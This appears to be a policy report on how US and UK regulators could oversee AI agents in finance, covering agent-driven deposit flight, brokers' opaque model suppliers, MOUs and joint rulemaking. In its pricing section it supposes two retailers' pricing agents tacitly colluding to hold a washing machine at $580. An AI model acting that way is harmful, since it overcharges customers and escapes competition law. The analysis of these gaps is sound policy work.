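A deposit broker places other people's money in banks, often wherever it earns the most interest. Bank supervisors call such deposits "hot money" because they can leave as quickly as they arrive. Supervisors also worry that a failing bank will offer high rates through brokers to raise cash. Depositors have little reason to be wary, since federal insurance covers each of them up to $250,000 per bank. If the bank fails, the insurance fund bears much of the loss.

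US law deals with the problem by restricting banks. A well-capitalized bank, which has plenty of shareholders' money to absorb losses, may accept brokered deposits freely. An adequately capitalized bank needs a waiver from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and a weaker bank may not accept them. Banking law gives the agencies no general power to supervise the brokers. The agencies have seldom needed that power, because brokers traditionally opened one large account for many customers, and the bank knew it was dealing with a broker.

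A bank may not know that AI agents are moving its deposits. Suppose 30,000 customers of a mid-sized bank each keep $15,000 there and have told their agents to hold cash wherever it earns the most. A rival raises its rate by half a percentage point. Each agent finds the new rate, opens an account in its user's name and requests a transfer through a service that connects bank accounts to outside software. By evening, $450 million has moved. The first bank sees 30,000 withdrawals by its own customers, and the rival sees 30,000 new depositors. Both may be able to tell that the accounts are connected to outside software, but they cannot see what instructions it follows, so neither reports a brokered deposit.

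It is also unclear whether these are legally brokered deposits. The statute defines a deposit broker as anyone in the business of placing other people's deposits or helping to place them. A 2020 FDIC rule includes companies with authority to move a customer's money to another bank, which seems to describe the deployer. But the statute excludes an agent whose primary purpose is not placing funds with banks. A deployer whose product also trades shares and buys household goods can argue that placing deposits is not its primary purpose, and adding more functions to the product would strengthen that argument.

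The FDIC caps the interest that weaker banks may offer on deposits generally, which limits how much a failing bank could attract through agents. This protection does not depend on identifying the broker, but it does not help a healthy bank that is losing deposits.

Fast withdrawals can destroy a bank. In March 2023, depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next. They were reacting to bad news about the bank, but AI agents looking for higher interest could drain a sound one. Agents built on the same model might also all withdraw at once.

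PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo earn no interest on about $1.6 trillion of their money. Bank deposits stay put largely because customers rarely shop for better rates. Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) reports that this inertia and technical hurdles make a mass transfer by agents unlikely any time soon. Inertia is a good reason to expect slow adoption of such agents. It is less reassuring once a customer has switched an agent on, because the customer then does not have to do anything more.

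Some banks have begun to close the gap themselves. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest US banks now turn away agents that use a customer's login, and that outside agents may view accounts but cannot move money on their own. Such a ban works only if the bank can recognize an agent. In Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026), two industry leaders say banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

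The bans also suit the banks. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that the bans are arriving as competition for deposits intensifies. A bank supervisor might welcome a ban that keeps deposits stable, while a competition regulator might ask whether it keeps customers from finding better rates.

### A developer the financial regulator cannot inspect

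When a broker's agent runs on another company's model, FINRA can examine the broker, but the developer may hold the information FINRA needs. Suppose the developer updates its model overnight. The new version interprets "sell the weakest holding" slightly differently, so it sells steady shares and keeps volatile ones. FINRA asks the broker why customers' accounts have become riskier. The broker can hand over its instructions to the model and a log of the trades, but not the developer's training data or internal tests. An explanation generated by the model would not answer FINRA's question either, because models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable.

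According to Reed and colleagues, a regulated firm may be unaware of risks in its AI system because a supplier keeps what it knows confidential or does not realize that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way different companies' components work together, and appear only when the regulated firm starts using the system. More disclosure by the developer would help when information is being kept confidential, but it would not reveal a risk that nobody has found.

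Selling a general-purpose model does not by itself make the developer a broker or an adviser. The SEC can subpoena the developer's records during an investigation, and the FTC and the states can sue it for deception. But the regulators that supervise brokers do not routinely inspect the developer, and they have no say over when it updates the model. In the UK, the FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, warns of a related problem in a passage quoted by Reed and colleagues. It describes a possible gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and "the ability of the regulator to identify a de facto responsible party".

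Reed and colleagues would leave the regulated firm primarily responsible, but would also make suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI models and cloud services, funded the research. That is less of a concern because the proposal would subject companies like Microsoft to more regulation.

In crypto markets, an agent may have no supervised deployer. Fodouop and Ndiaye point out that in ordinary finance and commerce, firms must register and customers must identify themselves, which partly makes up for the lack of rules on agents. Crypto systems often lack those checks, and an agent can create other agents until it is very hard to find the person who started the chain. Fodouop and Ndiaye therefore want regulators to start by building the ability to identify agents and the people behind them.

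### Prices that rise without an agreement

Computer scientists often use "collusion" for a pattern of behavior, whereas competition lawyers usually look for an agreement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, follows the computer scientists' usage and describes agents as "colluding" without implying that they have any intent.

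Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require an agreement. Two rivals that keep their prices high merely by watching each other do not break it, and the Supreme Court said in 1993 that such tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". EU and UK law also prohibit "concerted practices", which are looser than an agreement but still require some contact or communication that replaces competition with cooperation. If four banks restricted AI agents within a week of one another, for example, that would not prove an agreement, since each bank could have had its own reasons.

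If two managers agree to use the same program to keep prices up, they have still fixed prices. When rivals give confidential data to a company that recommends prices to all of them, an authority can look for an agreement in their dealings with that company. In 2024, the US Justice Department made this kind of claim against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords.

The law is harder to apply when each firm acts separately. Suppose two retailers sell the same washing machine, and competition would bring its price down to $500. Each retailer buys its own pricing agent and tells it to maximize profit. Whenever one agent cuts the price, the other matches the cut within minutes, so neither retailer gains many customers from a discount. After this happens enough times, both agents hold the price at $580. The managers have never spoken, and neither knows why the price settled there.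 The example customer, who asked for a machine under $600, gets one and has no reason to complain about the extra $80.

If the agents sent each other messages about prices, an authority would have more evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether an exchange between two programs amounts to an agreement between their owners. Fodouop and Ndiaye note that agents lack the intent that many legal claims require, though their examples come from fraud rather than competition law.

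The retailers cannot easily solve the problem alone. The operator of a shared marketplace could set rules for every seller's agent, but no one has that authority on the open internet. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can occur when agents interact in ways that no single organization's controls cover.

The UK regulators' March 2026 paper listed such collusion as a competition concern. Karen Croxson's principle that businesses answer for their agents would make each retailer responsible for the price its agent sets, but it would not make that price unlawful when nobody agreed to it.

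### Telling a missing power from an unused one

The test for a missing power assumes that the head of a regulator wants to stop a harm immediately and has enough staff and money. If existing law would let the regulator obtain the facts and order a firm that could prevent the harm to make changes, the power exists but is unused. If the law would not allow one or both of these steps, some of the power is missing. If lawyers disagree about what the law allows, the power is contested until a court or the legislature settles the question.

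A regulator that has a power but hasn't used it can bring enforcement cases or write a rule, while one that lacks the power needs a new law. People who mistake an unused power for a missing one may spend years asking Congress for something that a regulator could do now. The opposite mistake can lead a regulator to bring a case it loses, leaving a precedent that narrows its mandate.

The search should go beyond the regulator that usually handles the product. *Duplicative Delegations* describes the US Code as "riddled" with provisions that could reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies. An agency may therefore have a relevant power that it has never used and that nobody associates with it. A regulator's view of its own power is useful evidence but not conclusive, because the regulator may have reasons to avoid a problem or to claim a new field.

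### Testing the claim that existing law is enough

Regulators, including the four UK regulators and FINRA, often respond to concerns about gaps by saying that existing law already covers AI agents. They have a good point. A firm should not escape the law on deception because software carried out the deception, and customers would be worse off if regulators waited for a special statute before acting. But holding a firm responsible for an agent does not show that the agent's conduct was illegal or that the firm could have prevented it.

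In the deposits case, existing law applies to both banks, and both may have obeyed it. The FDIC has unused powers and could try to narrow its reading of the primary-purpose exception, although that would not help a bank that cannot recognize an agent. Bank regulators could also make banks hold more cash and government debt against accounts connected to outside software. That would protect against sudden withdrawals but reduce banks' profits and probably their lending, especially at small banks. The CFPB might require connections to show when software can move money, but banks have challenged its first rule on such connections in court. None of these steps would let the FDIC order a deployer to slow its agents' withdrawals. Congress could add that power to the FDIC's mandate without creating the new AI agency that some people propose.

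The regulators' reply works better for the opaque model. The broker is responsible for what it offers and can refuse to use a model it cannot adequately test. That gives developers a reason to answer questions, at least if brokers can switch to another developer.

A US financial regulator may be able to inspect an AI model's developer when a bank uses the model but not when a broker does. Bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but the SEC and FINRA have no equivalent power over brokers' suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and the financial regulators can then make rules for the services it provides. UK regulators may therefore be able to oversee a major developer without a new statute if the Treasury designates it.

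The regulators' reply is weakest in the pricing case, at least in the United States. The FTC can challenge unfair methods of competition even without an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against four makers of gasoline additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The FTC's power over the two retailers is therefore contested.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is in a stronger position because it can investigate a whole market and impose remedies even if no firm has broken the law. Its predecessor did this with cement in 2014, when it found that features of the market led to coordination among the main producers and ordered one of them to sell a plant. That inquiry took two years, and pricing agents could change many times in that period.

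| Case | Power that exists | Power that is missing or contested | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposits moved by agents** | US bank regulators can set rules for banks | Missing: direct control over the deployer | Bank rules now; a statute to reach deployers |
| **Model the broker cannot inspect** | FINRA can examine the broker; the UK can designate critical suppliers | Missing: routine US inspection of brokers' model suppliers | Enforcement against brokers; a US statute to reach developers |
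| **Prices raised without agreement** | The UK can investigate and change a market | Contested: FTC action without an agreement | A UK market investigation; a US test case or statute |

A regulator that says existing law is enough should be able to name the provision it would use, the firm it would act against and the order it would issue. Buzbee's theory suggests that those details are worth insisting on, because a general assurance is easy to give and does not commit any particular agency to act.

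## Dividing the work by memorandum of understanding

Regulators that share responsibility for an AI agent can set out who will do what in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed agreement on how they will cooperate. Freeman and Rossi call the MOU perhaps the most common coordination tool in the US federal government. It is appealing because it is informal. Two agency heads can usually sign one without a vote in Congress or a public consultation, and many are under ten pages long.

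### What an MOU can and cannot do

An MOU works best between agencies that already have the powers they need. In 2005 the CFTC and the federal energy regulator agreed on how the energy regulator could request futures data and with whom it could share the data. In 2009 the EPA took the lead on efficiency labels for appliances, and the Department of Energy took the lead on a similar program for buildings. Under a 1954 agreement on prescription drug advertising, only one of the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC brings a case against a company, unless the public interest requires both to do so. Agencies also use MOUs to plan joint inspections and to promise to warn each other early about new rules.

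An MOU cannot give an agency a power that its statute does not. If neither the SEC nor the CFTC may inspect the example agent's deployer, they cannot acquire that power by agreeing to inspect it together. Judges will also interpret the statute independently of the agencies' agreement. MOUs resemble contracts, but courts generally do not enforce or review them. A customer who lost money because one agency failed to warn another could not sue over the broken promise. Freeman and Rossi cite a rare exception from 2006, in which a federal court in Colorado treated a commitment in a water agreement as reviewable.

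An MOU does not usually bind the next head of an agency either. A new chair can withdraw from it, or leave it in force and stop cooperating. Agencies often neglect their agreements. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an MOU the next year, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement with deadlines, a single shared record and different lead agencies. Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the initiatives in the article, which appeared little more than two years after the second agreement, so the case is better evidence that the first agreement failed than that the second succeeded.

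Outsiders may not know that an MOU exists. Freeman and Rossi found no general federal policy on MOUs and no single database of them, although some agencies publish their own. A deployer that hands records to one regulator may be unable to find out which others will see them. Freeman and Rossi recommend publishing MOUs that affect the public, and including measures of progress and an expiry date so that agencies must review them.

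### The SEC and the CFTC from 1981 to 2018

In February 1981 the SEC allowed the Chicago Board Options Exchange to trade options on Ginnie Maes, which are shares in pools of government-backed mortgages. The law treated Ginnie Maes as both securities and commodities. The Chicago Board of Trade, a rival exchange that already traded Ginnie Mae futures under CFTC oversight, challenged the SEC's decision in court. It had a large business to protect; according to the Seventh Circuit's *Board of Trade v. SEC* (1982), it sold about 2.3 million of these futures in 1981, each covering $100,000 of mortgage debt.

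While the case was pending, SEC chair John Shad and CFTC chair Philip Johnson agreed on a boundary that became known as the Shad-Johnson accord. The SEC would regulate options on securities, and the CFTC would regulate futures, including futures on broad stock indexes. The accord also ruled out futures on single stocks. A 2000 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that traders might have used such futures as substitutes for the stocks to avoid securities law.

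The agencies met legal and political challenges almost as soon as they began to act on the accord. According to an April 1982 speech published by the SEC (1982), two Chicago exchanges sued when the SEC approved options on Treasury securities. When the CFTC approved a stock-index future, Congressman John Dingell introduced a bill to suspend trading in all such futures. In February 1982 the CFTC proposed a rule to protect the accord from the pending case over Ginnie Mae options, but the court ruled first. On March 24 it held that, although the agencies had agreed on who should regulate these options, the law Congress had enacted gave the SEC no authority to permit them, and trading in them was illegal until the CFTC acted.

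Congress saved the accord by making it law. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Securities—Commodities Accord Amendments of 1982* (1982), the securities amendments passed both houses by October 1, 1982. The futures amendments followed in January 1983. The Justice Department describes the legislation as essentially implementing the agencies' agreement. The Supreme Court had vacated the Ginnie Mae ruling in 1982 because the dispute was moot.

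The new law still left courts to classify products that fit both categories. In 1989 the Seventh Circuit had to decide who regulated index participations, which tracked a basket of stocks. In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the court explained that the CFTC alone regulated anything that was both a security and a futures contract, while the SEC alone regulated anything that was both a futures contract and an option on a security. It ruled that the CFTC regulated index participations. Congress lifted the ban on single-stock futures in 2000. According to a CFTC summary, the agreement behind that change was that the two agencies would regulate these futures jointly.

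Congress never enacted the agencies' next general agreement, the SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* of March 2008. In it, the agencies promised to try to meet at least quarterly and to give each commission a confidential summary of every meeting. They also named the officials responsible for each subject. An addendum on new derivatives included a principle of "market neutrality", under which both agencies would try to let a borderline product trade under either one's rules.

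A replacement MOU in 2018 covered more kinds of firms and more data, but its procedural commitments were weaker. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC, SEC Sign New Memorandum of Understanding on Information Sharing* (2018) notes that it dropped the quarterly meetings, the written summaries and the principles for new products. The law firm did not expect much to change. By the end of 2019, however, some lawyers worried that the agencies were cooperating too much. *More Joint SEC-CFTC Actions Raise Concerns Over 'Piling On'* (Gray and Edwards, 2019) discusses the concern that a company could face penalties from both agencies. The MOU may have contributed little to this cooperation, since the agencies' enforcement staff already shared information under separate arrangements.

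### The agreement of March 2026

On March 11, 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins and CFTC chair Michael Selig replaced the 2018 agreement with a new *Memorandum of Understanding*, which is longer and more ambitious than its predecessors. In it, the chairs reject a "turf war" mentality and commit their agencies to a "minimum effective dose" of regulation. The memorandum creates no binding obligations and does not change either agency's authority.

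Under the notice clause, each agency will try to tell the other in advance about planned rules, investigations that could harm a shared firm or market, and serious events. If the SEC learned that the example agent was selling the wrong shares, it should probably tell the CFTC, because the same agent trades event contracts. But the clause applies only "to the extent practicable" and sets no deadline.

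The data clause covers requests about a specific incident or another matter of shared interest, but each agency decides whether to share its data. An agency that receives confidential data may use them in inspections, rulemaking and investigations, but should give notice before using them in an enforcement matter. Neither agency may pass the other's data to private regulators such as FINRA and the NFA without consent, unless the law requires it. This restriction could slow the response to a faulty AI agent, because FINRA and the NFA routinely inspect the firms that execute the agent's trades.

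The agencies will try to plan examinations together and share their findings. If both plan to inspect the same firm, they will consider a coordinated visit. The listed examples are all firms with matching registrations at both agencies, such as a company that is both a securities broker and a futures broker. The example agent uses one company for shares and another for event contracts, so neither company would necessarily be on both agencies' inspection plans. But the definition is broad enough to include them if the agencies choose.

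In enforcement, staff should identify a possible overlap at the start of an investigation and confer, where appropriate, before sending a Wells notice, which warns a company that staff may recommend charges. If both agencies plan to sue, they should discuss the charges, the penalties and who files first. The agencies promise only to "endeavor" to consult, and each can still bring its own case. This is weaker than the pledge to end duplicate examinations and enforcement actions that Valdez, Wink and colleagues (2026) describe in *SEC and CFTC Sign Landmark Memorandum of Understanding on Regulatory Harmonization*.

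The agencies will try to warn each other of proposals to list new derivatives or crypto products, and they plan joint interpretations of who regulates what. They also want to make room for "super-apps", which offer several kinds of financial product under tailored rules. An agent that trades both shares and event contracts fits this idea well. The memorandum mentions automated systems in its introduction but has no clause on AI agents, and it cannot determine how the agent's bank transfers or shopping are regulated.

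The two chairs, or people they choose, settle any dispute about how the memorandum operates, with no deadline and no outside arbitrator. Either agency can leave on 30 days' notice. The agencies are to meet "regularly and as needed", which is vaguer than the quarterly meetings promised in 2008.

### What followed the 2026 agreement

The first results were plans and consultations. Orrick's *CFTC and SEC announce memorandum of understanding on regulatory harmonization* (2026) reports that the agencies set up a Joint Harmonization Initiative alongside the MOU to work on product definitions, firms registered with both agencies and other shared subjects. Sidley's *U.S. CFTC, SEC Enter Into Historic Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) describes a new era of cooperation but notes that neither the MOU nor the initiative changed existing regulations.

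On June 26 the agencies asked for comments on portfolio margining, which lets a customer set aside less money when one position offsets the risk of another. Orrick's *SEC and CFTC seek comment on harmonizing portfolio margining frameworks* (2026) explains that current rules can force a customer to keep related positions in separate accounts. A change could affect an agent that holds both securities and derivatives. The request is an early step, and any joint rule would need a separate process.

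The SEC had meanwhile extended the arrangement to one of the private regulators. The SEC and NFA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which took effect on May 21, lets the two share inspection findings and discuss emerging risks. But a chain of bilateral agreements can slow the sharing of information. If the CFTC asks the NFA for information that came from the SEC, the NFA must tell the CFTC to ask the SEC directly. Newsroom America's *CFTC and USDA Sign MOU to Protect Integrity of American Agricultural Markets* (2026) reports that the CFTC also signed an agreement with the Department of Agriculture, announced in November.

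The action most relevant to AI agents came from the CFTC's staff alone. In a September 17 letter, they said they would not recommend enforcement against certain software companies that let people trade derivatives through registered firms, even if the companies had not registered as introducing brokers. According to Morrison Foerster's *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation* (2026), the software must not generate trading signals or use discretion in routing or executing orders, and the company must not hold customers' assets. The example agent would have trouble qualifying because it decides which holding is weakest. The letter also leaves open whether the SEC would regard the same company as a securities broker, which is the kind of question the March agreement was supposed to help answer.

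Personnel changes could soon test the agreement. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that Hester Peirce's resignation left the SEC with two members, Atkins and Mark Uyeda. Atkins, one of the MOU's two sponsors, was still chair. But the MOU depends heavily on both sponsors, who prefer lighter regulation, and a successor with different views could drop it within a month. The agencies also still compete for new jurisdiction, as the CFTC's attempt to gain authority over crypto spot markets shows.

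### How the antitrust agencies divide cases

The FTC and the Justice Department face a harder version of the problem, because both can investigate most mergers and most monopolies. They avoid duplication through a process called clearance. Before opening an investigation, one agency asks the other whether it objects. If both want the case, they compare how much experience each has with the industry. Staff settle most requests, and disputes go to more senior officials and eventually to the agency heads. Some cases can go only to the Justice Department, since the FTC cannot bring criminal charges or pursue banks.

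Delay matters most in mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify both agencies and then usually wait 30 days, during which one agency has to decide whether to demand more information. The 30 days keep running while the agencies argue over clearance. If they take 18 days to agree, the agency that gets the case has 12 days to review the deal. The companies can withdraw their filing and submit it again to give the agency more time, but that delays the merger.

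In March 2002 the agencies tried to end these disputes with a written agreement that assigned whole industries to one agency or the other. They said recent disputes had delayed investigations by about three weeks on average. The agreement gave computer software, telecommunications and media to the Justice Department, and computer hardware, energy and pharmaceuticals to the FTC. Senator Ernest Hollings objected to the FTC losing its role in media mergers. He chaired the committee that oversaw the FTC and the subcommittee that funded both agencies, and he threatened their budgets. The Justice Department abandoned the agreement in May.

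The two agencies went on dividing cases informally. In 2019 the Justice Department took Google and Apple, and the FTC took Facebook and Amazon. Within months the department began a broader review of online platforms that reportedly included Facebook. Its antitrust chief admitted to senators that the agencies sometimes wasted time on squabbles over who should investigate. Even so, each agency eventually sued the two companies it had taken.

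In June 2024 the agencies reportedly made a similar division for AI, with the Justice Department leading on Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and the FTC leading on Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the 2002 list, the assignments would probably have been reversed, since hardware went to the FTC and software to the Justice Department. This reversal is a good reason not to divide oversight of AI agents by industry, especially when one agent works in several.

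The 2024 division has had mixed results. The Justice Department reportedly examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a software company, but Nvidia completed the deal in December 2024. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, based on a study it had begun before the division. The FTC's September 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic goes well beyond the competition issues the agencies divided in 2024.

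Clearance suits agencies whose powers are nearly the same, because the one that steps aside gives up little. It would work badly for the example agent, because if the SEC cleared an incident to the FTC and stepped aside, the only federal-level inspection of the broker would be through FINRA. The regulators need to agree on the order in which they act, with each keeping its powers.

### Clauses for the example agent

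Connecting every pair of regulators in the earlier US table would take 28 agreements, even if each row counted as one regulator. A single MOU with several signatories would be simpler. It could include FINRA and the NFA from the start, and states could join when they were ready. These draft clauses cover the most urgent matters.

1. A regulator that obtains the agent's logs tells the other signatories within two working days. Each of them may have a copy on request and may use it in its own inspections and investigations without asking again.
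2. A regulator tells every signatory's duty officer within 24 hours if it learns that the agent has acted outside customers' instructions in 100 or more accounts, or has wrongly cost them $1 million in total. If the losses are continuing, the limit is four hours.
3. The regulator that can get a firm to stop the harm soonest acts first. The others keep their powers, and may act immediately if customers are still losing money.
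4. If two regulators claim the first move, or nobody does, their heads decide within one working day. If they fail to decide, the regulator that received the first report takes charge for 60 days.
5. The signatories publish the number of meetings, incident notices, joint inspections and disputes every six months. The agreement expires after two years unless they renew it.

The numbers are starting points, and regulators should change them once they have seen real incidents. The thresholds in the second clause are low because an agent can repeat a mistake across many accounts quickly.

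Suppose the agent's model changes overnight, and on Monday morning the agent starts selling every losing holding instead of only the weakest. The futures firm notices and tells the NFA that 400 customers have complained. The NFA has four hours to tell the other regulators. The deployer could switch the agent off, but the FTC would generally need a court order to force it to. The broker can refuse the agent's orders within minutes, so FINRA acts first, calling the broker to ask it to refuse them. The NFA asks the futures firm to do the same, while the FTC demands the deployer's logs.

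Getting the logs is the hardest part, because the MOU does not bind the deployer. The broker can show what the agent sold, but may not know what the customer asked for. Regulators would have to get the full logs by consent or through existing powers, such as an FTC demand. The SEC or the CFTC could also make access to logs a condition of a no-action letter, which would give deployers who want the letter a reason to agree.

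The logs would contain a great deal about a customer's spending and savings, so sharing them more widely would put more of the customer's privacy at risk. The SEC and NFA agreement has safeguards worth copying. Only staff and contractors who need the information may see it, both organizations encrypt it, and each promptly reports a significant leak to the other. Some of the legal groundwork for sharing also exists between agencies that seldom work on the same products. The FTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the CFTC already helps the two agencies exchange confidential information.

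The fourth clause also covers incidents that no regulator claims. Under Buzbee's theory, that outcome is at least as likely as a fight. Putting the first regulator to hear of an incident temporarily in charge is arbitrary and could discourage a busy regulator from looking for complaints, but it ensures that someone is responsible while the agency heads argue. The clause cannot require any regulator to bring a case.

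### Signs that an MOU is not working

An MOU can remain in force for years after the agencies have stopped using it. An auditor, a legislator or a new agency head can see several signs of this, although each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **No meetings for six months** | Staff talk informally every week | Dates, attendance and decisions |
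| **No referrals or incident notices** | There were no serious incidents | Complaints each agency received about the same agent |
| **Notices that arrive after the press reports** | The agency learned late itself | When staff first knew |
| **Duplicate requests to one firm** | The agencies need different records | The firm's list of requests, side by side |
| **Disputes that stay open** | The law is unclear | How long customers went without protection |
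| **No published results** | The cases are confidential | Totals that identify no company |

The second row is the most useful because it compares activity under the MOU with evidence from outside it. If the FTC received 300 complaints about an agent and FINRA received 200, and neither told the other, a lack of incidents does not explain the absence of referrals. Meeting counts are easier to collect but also easier to inflate, since officials can meet every month without deciding anything.

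Regulators can test the arrangement before a real failure occurs. One regulator can send the others a mock report of an agent selling the wrong shares on a Friday evening, then record how long each duty officer takes to answer and whether the officers agree on whom to call.

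## Writing rules jointly

An MOU cannot require a firm to do anything. If regulators want every broker, futures firm and bank to keep the same records of what an AI agent does, they need rules, which they can write together. In joint rulemaking, two or more regulators issue one rule or matching rules. This binds agencies more tightly than the forms of consultation that Congress also uses.

### From consultation to concurrence

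Officials in different agencies regularly talk to each other without a statute requiring it. Freeman and Rossi mention a group from several federal agencies that met over lunch for 25 years to exchange information. Formal tools add duties to this informal contact, and the table lists the tools from loosest to tightest.

| Tool | What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Optional consultation** | Nothing, though the statute invites it to ask | The EPA may consult other agencies before registering a pesticide |
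| **Mandatory consultation** | Ask before acting | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could harm endangered species |
| **Public response** | Publish the other agency's comments and answer them | The EPA must do this for pesticide rules if the Department of Agriculture comments within 30 days |
| **Default position** | Follow the other agency's advice unless it conflicts with the law | The federal energy regulator must do this when it licenses hydropower dams |
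| **Concurrence** | Get the other agency's consent | The Interior Department needs the EPA's consent to rules on coal mining waste |
| **Joint rule** | Agree on a text with the other agencies and issue it together | The EPA and the highway safety agency set vehicle standards this way in 2010 |

The order is only approximate, because a tool can be stronger in practice than in law. An agency that consults wildlife officials can reject their advice, but it risks penalties and defeat in court if it does, so their advice works almost like a veto.

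Suppose the SEC is drafting a rule on share orders from AI agents, and the CFTC thinks the rule would leave agents stuck halfway through trades that also involve event contracts. If consultation were optional, the SEC might never hear this concern. A duty to respond in public would require the SEC to publish the warning and answer it, and a court could later consider whether the answer made sense. This would add perhaps a month or two to the rulemaking. A concurrence requirement would give the CFTC more protection, but it would also let the CFTC block the rule by not replying.

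### How agencies write a joint rule

Joint rules come in two forms. The agencies may issue a single rule that appears in one place in the federal code, or each may put a nearly identical rule in its own part of the code, which Freeman and Rossi call a common rule. The procedure is much the same for both forms.

1. Staff from each agency form a team, check that each agency has the necessary authority, and draft a text with an explanation.
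2. Each agency approves the proposal. Commissions vote, while an agency with a single head needs only a signature. The White House may review it too.
3. The agencies publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and take public comments, often for 60 days.
4. The team revises the text and responds to the main comments. If the revision goes beyond what the public could have expected, the agencies have to propose the rule again.
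5. Each agency approves the same final text, and the agencies publish it with a date on which it takes effect.

Each extra agency makes joint rulemaking slower. If one commissioner wants a change at the last step, it goes back to all the other agencies. The agencies must also analyze different things. The SEC has to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation, while the CFTC must weigh its own list of costs and benefits.

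Joint rules are uncommon. The National Archives gave Freeman and Rossi counts of 98 joint rules in 2008, 137 in 2009 and 139 in 2010, out of roughly 3,500 rules a year. The 2010 share was 3.9%, though it could be somewhat higher depending on how one counts the total. These counts predate most of the rules that Dodd-Frank required agencies to write together.

Agencies that need to act quickly can issue joint guidance instead. Guidance usually needs no comment period but, unlike a rule, it does not bind firms. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced their guidance on model risk. The new guidance does not cover agentic AI.

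### The vehicle rule of 2010

In May 2009 President Obama announced that the EPA and the highway safety agency would set vehicle standards together. Carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the safety agency, greenhouse gas standards from the EPA, and California's own greenhouse gas standards, which 13 other states had adopted. The two federal agencies published their final rule in May 2010, with a target average of 35.5 miles per gallon, or 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, by 2016.

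The agencies had to reconcile two statutes. Carmakers could pay a fine instead of meeting the fuel economy standards, as some European makers of fast cars had long done, but the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA accept fines in place of compliance. The agencies therefore gave companies that sold few cars a temporary alternative standard. They also agreed on how many years a carmaker could save or borrow credits for beating the standards, and on one set of tests and reports.

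Conditions were unusually good. Both agencies already had the powers they needed, and the President wanted the rule. The major carmakers wanted a single national standard badly enough to promise in writing not to sue. California agreed to accept compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own. Staff from the two agencies often met daily, and the GAO concluded that each agency had significant input into both sets of standards. The GAO's view is a helpful check on the account by Freeman, who had worked on the policy.

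The partnership lasted about a decade. The agencies issued a second joint rule in 2012, covering cars up to model year 2025. In 2020, under President Trump, they used the same process to weaken the standards. The EPA's inspector general later found that the highway safety agency had done the main technical work for that rule and left EPA technical staff out of much of it. From 2021 the agencies issued their standards separately. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel economy standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and states and environmental groups sued.

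Writing the rule together kept the agencies from contradicting each other, but it did not stop a new administration from changing the policy. The 2020 rule also shows that two agencies may sign a rule when only one of them did the analysis, and a joint rule on AI agents could have the same problem.

### The incentive pay rule

Section 956 of Dodd-Frank required six agencies to issue rules or guidelines against bonuses that encourage excessive risk at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The six are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the SEC, and the regulators of credit unions and housing finance. Congress gave them until April 21, 2011. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025), they formed a working group but never finished. Some agency leaders wanted general principles, and others wanted specific and stricter requirements.

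The agencies proposed a rule on incentive-based compensation in 2011 and another in 2016. In May 2024 the FDIC, the OCC and the housing finance regulator adopted the 2016 text as a new proposal, and the credit union regulator followed, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not. FDIC's *Agencies Issue Proposal on Incentive-Based Compensation* explains that the proposal could not appear in the Federal Register until all six had adopted it, so the agencies that had done so posted it on their own websites. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said it would not advance unless every agency joined.

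In March 2025 the FDIC's new Republican-led board withdrew from the proposal, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay* (2025) reports. The SEC also moved the rule from its short-term agenda to its long-term one that year, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on a blog about executive pay.

All six agencies had agreed with the GAO's recommendation to finish the rule as soon as practicable, but none had made real progress when the GAO followed up between December 2025 and March 2026. The housing finance regulator said it was ready to resume work "when all of the agencies are amenable". The SEC asked to close the matter because it could not carry out section 956 alone. Buzbee's theory of neglected problems usually concerns cases where nobody has put a regulator in charge. Here Congress named six regulators and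 set a deadline, but the duty to act jointly still gave each a reason to wait.

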